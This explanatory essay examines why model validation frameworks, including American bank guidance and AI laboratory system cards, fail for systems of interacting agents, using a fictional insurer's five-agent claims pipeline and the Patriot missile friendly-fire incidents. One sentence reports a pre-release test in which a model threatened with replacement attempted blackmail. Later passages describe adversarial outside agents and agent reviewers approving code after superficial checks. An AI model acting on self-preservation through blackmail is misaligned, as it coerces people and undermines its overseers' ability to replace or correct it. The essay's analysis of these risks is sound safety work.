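# Why validation frameworks built for single models fail for systems of interacting agents

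## What single-model validation checks and what it assumes

Model validation means checking whether a model does the job its users want and finding where it stops doing so. A bank validates the model that estimates how many of its borrowers will default. An AI laboratory tests a new language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) before selling access to it. Their methods have little in common, but both organisations practise single-model validation, in which they treat one model as a bounded unit with an owner and a stated use, and gather evidence about it before and during use.

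Many organisations now use language models in groups. An agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Its tools might include a customer database, an email account or a payment system. An orchestration is a set of agents that do a task together, along with the rules for which agent passes work to which. A handoff is a point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The first agent often passes on only text, such as a summary or a recommendation, without the source documents.

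Systems of interacting agents are hard to validate because every agent can pass its own tests while the group does the wrong thing, and because often nobody owns or controls the group. The extent of these problems depends on what existing frameworks check and on what must be true for evidence about one model to apply to a system of models.

### An insurer's claims system

A fictional motor insurer settles claims with five agents. When a driver reports a collision, the orchestrator agent opens a case and sends work to the other four. The intake agent reviews the driver's account and photographs, obtains a repair estimate and writes a summary of the loss. The coverage agent compares that summary with the policy and works out how much the insurer owes. The fraud agent scores the claim for signs of deception. The payment agent then makes payments of up to $5,000, and a human adjuster has to approve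 larger ones.

Claims operations owns the orchestrator, intake and coverage agents; the special investigations unit owns the fraud agent; and finance owns the payment agent. All five run on the same language model, which the insurer rents from a vendor that sets the update schedule. Repair shops use their own agents, which send prices to the intake agent, answer its questions and respond to its counter-offers. The insurer cannot inspect or change these outside agents.

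Suppose each unit tests its own agent on a thousand past claims and all five pass. The insurer's board wants to know whether it can trust the payments. These results are relevant evidence, but nobody has yet run a claim through all five agents while they interact with a repair shop's agent.

### What validation involves under the American bank guidance

American bank supervisors have written one of the fullest accounts of what validating a model involves. It does not bind insurers, but it spells out steps that other industries often leave implicit. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2). It replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard reference since April 2011.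 The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates and is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such a theory. How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A model that helps satisfy a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier.

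A validator reviewing a model that predicts mortgage defaults, for example, starts with conceptual soundness, which covers the design, the choice of data, the assumptions and the tests that the developers ran. The validator asks why the model uses income and house prices, and whether the developers tried it on loans it had not seen (out-of-sample testing) and on a later period (out-of-time testing). Where the theory is hard to examine directly, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models.

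Outcomes analysis then compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of loans would default and 3% did, the validator checks whether the gap exceeds the bank's thresholds, and the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring repeats this comparison as products, clients and markets change. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs the model, it may use it sooner, but the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

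This scheme relies on people as much as on tests. The agencies describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who have the skill to find faults, the independence to report them, and the standing in the organisation to get them fixed. Sound governance also identifies who is responsible for each activity, from development through validation to monitoring. Most banks keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, with enough information about each to understand its risks.

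Banks validate vendor models in the same way but with less information, because they may never see the vendor's code, data or methodology. The agencies still expect sound practice to include understanding the vendor model's design and performance, monitoring it, and evaluating any customisation. They are also revising their broader guidance on outside suppliers, and were still collecting comments on a new version in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

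### Why the guidance leaves agents out

None of this would formally apply to a system like the insurer's, even if a bank ran it. In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they tell banks to let their general risk management and governance practices guide the controls on anything the guidance does not cover.

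The definition of a model would have fitted agents badly anyway. The fraud agent's score is a quantitative estimate, but the coverage agent produces a written judgement about what a policy covers, and the payment agent transfers money.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion shortly afterwards in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-moving technologies may need a different approach. She also said that the new guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI applications.

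In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC announced that the three regulators would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk, particularly from generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that they had done so. On 4 November, the OCC (2026), acting alone, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

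The framework is advice to examiners and creates no duties for banks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt the frequency, scope and independence of its checks. Reasons to adapt them include how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and its reliance on models that a vendor updates continuously. All three apply to the claims system.

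Opinion on the exclusion is divided. American Banker's news analysis *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Even so, three top American regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The regulators have not published a method for answering that question.

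Supervisors elsewhere define the scope more broadly. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority counts methods with qualitative outputs as models in its statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. It makes no exception for generative AI and expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for a bank's model risk framework. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. The coverage agent would be hard to leave out under either regime. Both regulators still organise much of the work around an inventory of individual models or AI uses, each with its own risk rating, so the broader scope includes agents but does not settle how to assess several of them together.

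### What AI laboratories test before release

The vendor in the example has done some validation of its own. AI laboratories evaluate a new model before release and publish many of the results in a system card, a report that can run to hundreds of pages. System cards developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document on a model's intended uses and measured performance. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other leading laboratories have since done the same for their models.

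A bank validator asks whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. A laboratory cannot know all the purposes its customers will have, so it looks for hazards that would matter in many of them. It tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether the model deceives its users, and how often it complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Outside testers sometimes examine the model as well, which provides a little of what bankers call effective challenge.

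Despite its name, a system card usually covers one version of one model, perhaps together with the laboratory's own filters and tools. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are typical. In one, researchers gave the model the role of an assistant at a fictional company with fictional staff, let it read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it, and recorded how often it attempted blackmail. Some later cards also report how well a model performs on a benchmark when it directs other models, but the laboratory chooses and controls every participant in those tests.

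The insurer can therefore learn a good deal about the vendor's model from a system card, but much less about the coverage agent, which adds the insurer's instructions, data and permissions to that model. The claims operations unit can fill that gap with its own tests, but neither its tests nor the vendor's cover the insurer's fraud agent or the repair shop's agent.

### The assumptions behind the checks

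Return to the five agents that passed, and suppose that each gave an acceptable output on 98% of its test cases. An analyst might multiply the five rates, get 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, and tell the board that about 90% of claims come out right. The multiplication requires more than the tests supply. Write Aᵢ for the event that agent i meets its specification on a claim. The chance that all five do so is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄),

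where the bar means "given that". The units measured none of these conditional rates. They measured each agent on its own test set, and the test figure can stand in for the conditional one only if the test cases resemble what the agent receives from its neighbours in use.

Even the correct product gives only the chance that every agent meets its own specification, while the board cares whether the insurer pays the right amount. If the specifications do not fit together, the insurer can pay the wrong amount even though every agent meets its own. The insurer can also pay the right amount when an agent fails, because the fraud agent might catch an error that the intake agent made.

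Validators seldom write these conditions down. They hardly need to for the mortgage model, since most of the conditions hold well enough. A validator or board relies mainly on six of them when reasoning from single models to a system.

1. Evidence about the parts adds up. Validation ends in a judgement on each model, and an organisation that relies on those judgements treats a collection of sound models as a sound system, or at least as one whose failure rate it can calculate from theirs. Suppose the intake agent reports repair costs with sales tax, as its specification requires, and the coverage agent's specification expects costs without it. Both agents pass every test, and the insurer overpays on each claim.

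2. Test inputs resemble real inputs. Out-of-sample and out-of-time tests both rely on this, since past records stand in for future cases. The coverage agent's thousand test claims came with summaries by human clerks. In use it reads summaries by the intake agent, which may be tidier and may omit different things. If claims operations rewrites the intake agent's instructions, the coverage agent's inputs change although nobody has touched the coverage agent.

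3. Checks fail independently. An organisation adds a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one missed. If two checks each miss 10% of bad claims and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of bad claims get past both. If they miss the same claims, 10% get past, and the second check has added nothing. The insurer's agents all run on one vendor's model, so there is reason to doubt that their misses are unrelated.

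4. A model's behaviour, and the world it meets, do not depend on what other agents do in response. Outcomes analysis works best when the outcome is an outside yardstick. House prices do not normally move because one bank's model has forecast them. A repair shop's agent, on the other hand, can raise its next estimate after seeing which prices the intake agent accepted. Finance has long known exceptions to this assumption, such as trading models that move the prices they predict, so agents have not created the problem. They do make it routine.

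5. One party owns the unit. Somebody must be able to order the tests, see the results and impose a remedy, and effective challenge depends on that authority. Finance can correct the payment agent but not the fraud agent, and no one at the insurer can correct the vendor's model or a repair shop's agent. Engineers call a system whose parts are useful alone, and serve their own owners' purposes at least in part, a system of systems, and they distinguish several types by how much central authority exists.

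6. Changes are known, and rare enough to re-test. Under SR 11-7 banks were to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no interval and lets the frequency of validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes, which is more flexible but still presupposes that the bank knows when a change has happened. What matters for an orchestration is its configuration, the exact set of models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and links in force at one time. If a full validation takes six weeks and some part of the configuration changes every two, the insurer will never finish testing the system it is actually running.

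The assumptions depend on one another. An unannounced vendor update breaks the sixth, and may also break the second by altering the intake agent's summaries. The assumptions also differ in how much harm their failure causes. Mismatched tax conventions are a plain defect that a competent integration test would find in an afternoon. A repair shop's agent that adapts to the insurer's behaviour is harder to test for, because no fixed set of test cases includes what it will do next.

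### Does the existing guidance already cover interaction?

Defenders of the existing frameworks can reply that bank supervisors noticed much of this long ago. SR 26-2 describes sound practice as assessing model risk both individually and in aggregate. Aggregate risk reflects "interactions and dependencies ...", reliance on common assumptions, data or methodologies, and anything else that could harm several models and their outputs at once. SR 11-7 contained nearly the same words in 2011. The passage covers the first and fourth assumptions listed above under interactions and dependencies, and the third under common methodologies. A bank that took it seriously would have to do more than validate five models separately.

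The exclusion of agents does not defeat this defence. A bank can apply a principle voluntarily, and it still has a general duty to operate safely even if a footnote narrows the scope of one document. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners already have tools they can use to see that such systems operate safely. On this view, the insurer's problem is a lack of diligence, and a new framework would mostly restate the old one.

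The defence is right about the principle but much weaker on method. SR 26-2 contains two sentences on aggregate risk and a further mention under the model inventory, which should support risk management "at the individual and aggregate levels". The agencies do not say how to measure aggregate risk or test for it, who should assess it, or what result would be unacceptable. The sections on validation deal instead with the reliability of "a given model".

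The guidance names families of techniques for validating single models, but none for interactions among models. For single models it lists out-of-sample testing, back-testing, outlier analysis and benchmarking, which is enough for a validator who has never seen a default model to know roughly what to do. It prescribes no particular statistical test in either case, which is reasonable for a statement of principles that covers very different banks.

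The OCC's November framework comes closer to the subject but does not fill the gap. Morrison Foerster lists interdependencies as a factor a bank could weigh when it classifies the risk of an AI use, and notes that operational resilience plans may address outside agents that interact through the bank's channels. Both points would apply to the insurer and its repair shops. But the OCC says it does not mean to imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk" (SI is its abbreviation for super intelligence). An examiner could ask a bank about interdependencies but would have no stated expectation for judging the answer.

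A usable method would need at least a map of which outputs feed which inputs, a way to test the models running together, and a rule for when a change to one model requires re-testing another. It would also need a person with authority over the result, and probably an inventory entry for the whole system alongside those for its agents. Banks have managed without much of this for traditional models partly because the connections were simple. A default model passes a number to a loss model, which passes a number to a capital model, along a path that the bank set up and can freeze during testing. The insurer's agents pass one another free text, some of which comes from companies that benefit from a higher repair bill.

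## What system-of-systems engineering learned about independently owned parts

Engineers who build air defences and communication networks have long worked on systems of systems, and they call each independently run part a constituent system. They often cannot order an owner to change a part, so they have had to find other options. Their experience helps separate the problems the insurer shares with outside companies from those one of its own managers could fix.

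### Two tests for independence

Engineers usually define a system as a set of components that together do something none of them could do alone. A personal computer is a system of systems by that definition, because its disk drive and monitor are also systems, so the term is too broad to be useful. Some writers had therefore reserved the term for large, complex systems spread over a wide area. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two tests instead.

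An assembly counts as a system of systems only if its parts are both operationally and managerially independent. Operational independence means that the parts would still be useful to their own users if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the parts actually do run independently. Their owners acquire them separately, keep them running after they join the whole, and manage them at least partly for their own purposes.

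Maier illustrated the tests with air defence. A network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if no single authority buys or commands it all. A single missile, however complicated, is not, because its motor and sensor do not operate independently. The network would also fail the tests if one authority ran it and removed everything that let the parts work alone. It does not matter whether the network covers hundreds of square miles or fits on one ship, because distance limits how quickly the parts can communicate but does not determine who makes the decisions.

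The tests matter because a designer who doesn't control the parts can't redesign them, but can still influence what passes between them. Maier therefore concluded that in a system of systems the interfaces are the architecture. In most cases that means communication standards. The Internet, for example, consists of networks with thousands of owners, held together by an agreement about how to format and address packets of data.

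A standard also has to give each owner a reason to adopt it. The MPEG video standard specified how a player decodes a video stream, but its designers deliberately left encoding open. Any compliant player could then show any compliant video, which enlarged the market, and companies could still compete on encoding quality. Maier thought designers should plan for such incentives from the start, since they usually cannot force anyone to take part.

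Parties that agree on a format must also agree on what the data in it means. Maier gave the example of a road-traffic network in which a car reports that it is going "from here to there", which is useless unless every receiver defines places the same way. A repair estimate with a "total cost" field has the same problem if one side includes sales tax and the other does not.

Maier's evidence came from examining a few real systems in retrospect. He conceded that formal experiments are not really possible in this field, since nobody builds a large system twice to compare methods. His tests are therefore better used as a guide to what to ask than as a proven theory of why systems fail.

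### Who can order a change

Maier divided systems of systems into directed, collaborative and virtual types by their degree of central control, though he was less confident about this division than about the two tests. American defence engineers later added a fourth type, "acknowledged", and the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) sets out all four. The easiest way to tell them apart is by who can order a constituent system to change.

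| Type | Who can order a change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, who runs the whole for set purposes | An air defence network under one command |
| Acknowledged | Each part's owner; the manager of the whole has goals and a budget but must negotiate | Many US military programmes in 2008 |
| Collaborative | Each part's owner; the main participants agree on standards and can shut out those who ignore them | The Internet |
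| Virtual | Each part's owner; the whole has no manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, a national economy |

In an acknowledged system of systems, a manager has a title and some funding, but other departments own the parts and have their own budgets, users and plans. Most of the programmes the Department of Defense studied for its guide were of this type. It expected more because it was asking existing systems to work together without reorganising the offices that owned them.

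Most real systems of systems combine several of the types in the table, and the mixture can change over time, according to *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. The Internet, for example, began as a directed project of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and became collaborative as control dispersed.

Maier mainly warned about builders who overestimate their control. They tend to remove duplicate equipment and fallbacks to save money, because they expect every part to be there when they need it. He thought the International Space Station, then under construction, showed the danger. National space agencies were building its components separately, yet the components could do very little without one another. One Russian component had to keep the whole assembly in orbit, and the American-led organisation in charge had limited influence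 over whether it would arrive on time or at all. The station passed Maier's test of independent management but failed his test of independently useful parts, and he observed that systems which pass only one of his tests are typically troubled.

Builders can also mistake one type of system for another. The designer of a directed system can require a part to act against its owner's interest, at least to some extent. A collaborative system that depends on this will probably fail once the owners notice that it harms them. In a virtual system, even the purpose can change. Researchers created the Web to exchange scientific data, and its users soon found commercial, political and illegal uses for it.

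### How Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same few weeks, Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

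A British Tornado was the first aircraft lost, on the night of 22 March, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft had passed its checks. Before engine start, ground crew tested its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically to a radio challenge from friendly forces, and found that it worked. The navigator later checked the switches at the appropriate times, and the crew flew the published speeds and heights for a return to base. But the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that the cockpit did not display. The crew did not know that their IFF had failed, so they could not use the procedures for flying without it.

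The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their computer classified targets partly by flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it began to descend. The battery challenged the aircraft and received no reply. The crew did not have the codes for an unencrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

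The Tornado's encrypted IFF was plainly broken, and investigators concluded that a reply from it would have prevented the attack. But Caplin (2004), the defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Narrower classification criteria or a return route that took account of where the Patriot batteries were might also have saved it. These weaknesses lay in what each side assumed about the other, and a test of the aircraft or the battery alone could easily have missed them. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. This tests the connection in use, which a ground test of the equipment cannot do.

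The second loss, on 2 April, weakens the case that better links would have helped. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The links between these units worked, but they spread the error. Data from more sources would have helped only if some of it had contradicted the first report.

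The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls across the incidents. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the AEGIS warships could not form a common picture of the airspace because they lacked the necessary links and shared methods for matching radar tracks. Patriot also ran largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but there were some 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements.

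That last imbalance shows how little ordinary testing could have revealed. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false alarms. A thousand successful trials would provide almost no evidence about an error that rare.

Maier had classed air defence as a directed system because the military forms a single chain of command, but he warned that control weakens wherever a system crosses from one service to another. During the Iraq war, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries. The Defense Science Board wrote that people tend to assume these systems routinely share data and match their targets, but that they were far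 from doing so. That assumption is very close to the mistake Maier had described five years before the war, although the Board did not use his terms and cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

### Three tiers of agent governance

Researchers have begun to ask the same kind of question about AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute prepared the report for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

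Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules, which they may negotiate or take from a marketplace or platform. Each still controls only its own agents. In open environments there is no shared authority, and Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to assume that any agent it meets may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

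The tiers correspond loosely to the older types. Singular governance covers ordinary systems and directed ones, federated governance mostly resembles the collaborative type, and open environments resemble the virtual type. But Maier looked at the independence of the parts, while Reid and colleagues look at the rules between them, so the two schemes can classify the same system differently. For example, two rival retailers' pricing agents on a tightly run marketplace are fully independent by Maier's tests, but they share a good deal of governance.

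The newer scheme has the advantage of showing validation planners who could act on a finding. An organisation that governs every agent can impose a message format or a joint test on its own authority. Under federated governance, it needs the other participants to agree, and the agreement may also have to specify who pays when something goes wrong. In open environments, some remedies have no provider. For instance, Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, although the technical standards for doing so already exist.

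They also use "organisation" broadly, to mean any unit with governing authority, including a division or team within a company. An insurer with a single chief executive might therefore be running a federated system without knowing it.

### Applying the tests to the claims system

The insurer's five agents mostly fail the test of operational independence. The orchestrator has no use without the other agents, and the payment agent needs instructions on what to pay. The fraud agent comes closest to passing, because the special investigations unit could use it to score other kinds of claim. Managerial independence is a little stronger, because the three business units may have different priorities, such as speed for claims operations and catching fraud for investigators. But all three belong to one company, whose executives can overrule them.

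The insurer's internal problem is therefore mainly organisational. If nobody has authority over all five agents together, the chief executive can appoint someone this week, and that person can order a joint test and settle whether estimates include tax. Treating the business units as independent owners who must negotiate would be the opposite of the mistake Maier stressed, and it would also cost more. Independent parts duplicate one another's abilities, and Maier argued that a system of systems is always more expensive than a single system built for the same purpose.

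An insurer that appoints a coordinator without giving them power over the units' budgets or release dates will end up with an acknowledged system, in which the coordinator has to bargain for every change, as the managers of many American military programmes do. That may be tolerable, but the insurer should choose this arrangement knowingly.

The vendor's model is a harder case. Taken alone, it passes both tests, since it serves many other customers and the vendor decides when to update it. But the insurer's agents cannot run without it, so the insurer depends completely on a component whose schedule it does not control, much as the builders of the space station depended on Russia. Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This makes sense for counting agents, because the model is not a separate party to the negotiation, but it is less helpful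 for deciding who can order a change.

Maier's remedy was to design the station to keep running with any component removed, and to accept the extra cost. The insurer might do the same by keeping enough human clerks to process urgent claims, or by preparing a second vendor's model to take over. The second model would need its own validation with all five agents before the insurer could rely on it.

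The repair shops' agents pass both tests. They would keep quoting prices and booking work if the insurer disappeared, and the shops run them to earn money. If the insurer has a network of approved shops that have signed its terms, the arrangement is collaborative, or federated in the newer scheme. If drivers can choose any garage, some agents will share no rules with the insurer.

A validation plan should not depend on a shop's agent disclosing that a cheaper part would do. The insurer can instead work on the interface and the incentives. It could require itemised estimates in a fixed format, define each field, and pay faster when an estimate matches the final invoice. A shop might accept these requirements in return for faster payment.

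### When the comparison adds little

Few companies seem to have a system like this. Reid and colleagues spoke to people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and by mid-2026 they had found that deliberate coordination among several agents was rare. They had yet to see an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, as the fictional insurer has done. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents already create helpers to work on parts of a task in parallel.

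Many of the systems with several agents were also simpler than "multi-agent" suggests. One agent would pass a customer's query to a specialist and take no further part, so often only one agent was active at a time. The specialist received the full original request, sometimes with a structured form, which left little room for misunderstanding. Misunderstanding is more likely in the claims system, because the coverage agent works from another agent's summary.

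These findings are a snapshot from conversations with a selection of companies, and the study notes that the field is moving fast. Products that connect agents across departments already exist, and the study's own examples include an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow. Still, the findings support a sensible default. If one company owns every agent, work moves in a fixed sequence, and the company can freeze the whole system during testing, it needs a good integration test and a named person in charge. Under Maier's tests, this would be an ordinary system, and the literature on independent owners has little to add.

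The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) states in a summary of the research, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, that none of the failure modes is entirely new. It adds that agents make them faster and more widespread while leaving people fewer chances to step in.

The comparison with radars and networks is also imperfect. Separately owned systems usually have different designs, but two companies' agents may run on the same underlying model and share its blind spots, so independent ownership does not guarantee independent errors. Interfaces between agents are looser too. Internet equipment can discard a packet that breaks the rules, whereas a language model will try to interpret almost any text it receives. A communication standard therefore protects the insurer only if ordinary software enforces it before the text reaches the agent.

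The strongest reason to take the comparison seriously is that a company can acquire an independently owned part without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place a system under singular governance because they designed it to deal with human customers or suppliers. If a supplier starts using an agent, or a customer files a request through an AI browser, an agent that the organisation does not govern has joined the system. Engineers have met this before in what SEBoK calls "accidental" or "discovered" systems of systems, which people recognise only once they have become important.

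Suppose the insurer tested its intake agent when every repair shop still had a person answering messages. A large chain of garages then hands that job to an agent. The insurer has changed nothing, so its configuration records look the same, and the messages may even carry the same employee's name. But the new agent might answer within seconds, at any hour, and keep trying different prices until one is accepted. The insurer can ask shops to declare their agents, but Reid and colleagues consider this unenforceable because an undeclared agent can use the channel meant for people.

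For this reason they include agents that process claims documents among their examples of open environments, even when one company runs everything on its own side. They suggest giving these agents narrow goals and few powers, and having testers attack the system while posing as the outside party. The insurer's $5,000 limit on automatic payments is one such protection, though a shop's agent could still collect many small overpayments below it.

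## How errors pass from one agent to the next

Putting one manager in charge of all five agents would let the insurer settle disputes between its business units, but the agents could still pass errors to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers only systems that a single organisation controls, and still warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One failure it describes is a cascade, in which other agents pass on and reinforce one agent's mistake.

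### Adding correction to the arithmetic

Multiplying the five agents' 98% success rates gives a combined success rate of about 90%, or roughly 960 faulty claims in every 10,000. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated and, too pessimistically, that no agent ever fixes another's mistake.

A simple model can include such corrections. Treat the agents as a chain of five steps. Let e be the chance that an agent introduces a mistake into a claim that was correct when it arrived, and c the chance that it fixes a mistake made earlier. If wₖ is the share of claims that are wrong after step k, and w₀ = 0, then

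wₖ = (1 − c) wₖ₋₁ + e (1 − wₖ₋₁).

The first term gives the earlier mistakes that survive the step, and the second gives the new ones. Suppose each agent introduces errors into 2% of correct claims (e = 2%) and fixes 10% of earlier mistakes (c = 10%). The share of wrong claims is then 2% after the first agent, 3.8% after the second, 5.3% after the third, 6.7% after the fourth and 7.9% after the fifth. If each agent fixed half of the earlier mistakes, the final share would be 3.7%. Even perfect correction would leave about 2% wrong, because nobody checks the last agent's work.

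The insurer can learn almost nothing about c from its tests, since the test claims contained no other agent's mistakes to catch. There is also little reason to expect c to be high by default. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, a 2026 paper, explains why by comparing agents with electronic circuits. A circuit can tolerate noise by computing the same value several times and taking the majority result. Agents that divide up a task work on different parts of it, so there are no copies to compare, and the whole is right only if every part is. The coverage agent will catch the intake agent's mistakes only if someone has designed it to look for them.

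### Why the test score may not apply

The value of e is doubtful too. Claims operations measured the coverage agent's 2% error rate on summaries by human clerks, but in use the agent reads summaries by the intake agent. Let s be a summary, f(s) the coverage agent's decision, and y the correct decision according to the full claim file. Let L equal 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

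test error = E[L(f(s), y)], with (s, y) drawn from D(clerk),

error in use = E[L(f(s), y)], with (s, y) drawn from D(intake),

where E means the average and D is the distribution that the cases come from. The agent f is the same in both lines. The averages can still differ, and statisticians call this problem distribution shift.

For example, the coverage agent might be wrong on 1% of complete summaries and 20% of those that lack an important detail. If clerks leave out such a detail 5% of the time, the agent's error rate in testing is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. If the intake agent leaves one out 15% of the time, the coverage agent's error rate in use is about 3.9%, nearly double the test rate, even though nobody has changed the coverage agent.

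If testers work out the correct decision, y, from the summary instead of the claim file, the coverage agent can score perfectly while approving claims that the insurer should reject. The insurer can remove much of the doubt about the agent's score with little effort by running the thousand test claims through the intake agent first and giving the coverage agent the resulting summaries. The new score will be valid until somebody changes the intake agent.

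### How one claim can go wrong

Suppose a driver hits a post while delivering groceries for an app. Her insurance policy excludes paid deliveries. She mentions the delivery once, in the middle of a long account of the accident.

The intake agent has to find out how much it will cost to repair the collision damage, so it exchanges offers with the repair shop's agent. After several rounds, its goal has shifted slightly, to finding a price both sides will accept. It agrees to a package that includes repainting an old scratch.

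It then writes a summary of the damage and its cause, but leaves out the delivery. The coverage agent needs to know how the driver was using the car. Instead of asking, it assumes the most common answer, private use, and decides that the policy applies.

The summary also gives the repair cost as "$3,400 net". The shop used "net" to mean that it had already subtracted the driver's $500 deductible (the part of the bill she pays herself). The coverage agent reads "net" as "before tax", adds tax, and subtracts the deductible again.

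Finally, the payment agent checks that the amount matches the coverage agent's figure and that the shop's bank details are valid. Both checks pass, and the amount is below $5,000, so the agent pays. No agent has compared the payment with the driver's own account and her policy. A human adjuster who read the whole file would have had a good chance of noticing the delivery.

Dividing a task among agents creates some of this risk by itself. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one place, whereas agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss an unavoidable "coordination tax".

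### What researchers found in failed tasks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on these failures. It uses traces from seven multi-agent systems, each trace being a record of what every agent received, did and passed on during a task. Human experts used 150 traces to develop a list of 14 ways these systems fail. When the experts labelled traces independently, they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then helped apply the list to a collection of 1,642 traces.

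Each kind of mistake in the grocery example is similar to a failure on the list. Guessing instead of asking for clarification accounted for about 7% of the failures, and drifting away from the task for another 7%. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8%, and checks that reached the wrong conclusion for 9%. In one case, agents acting as software reviewers approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess.

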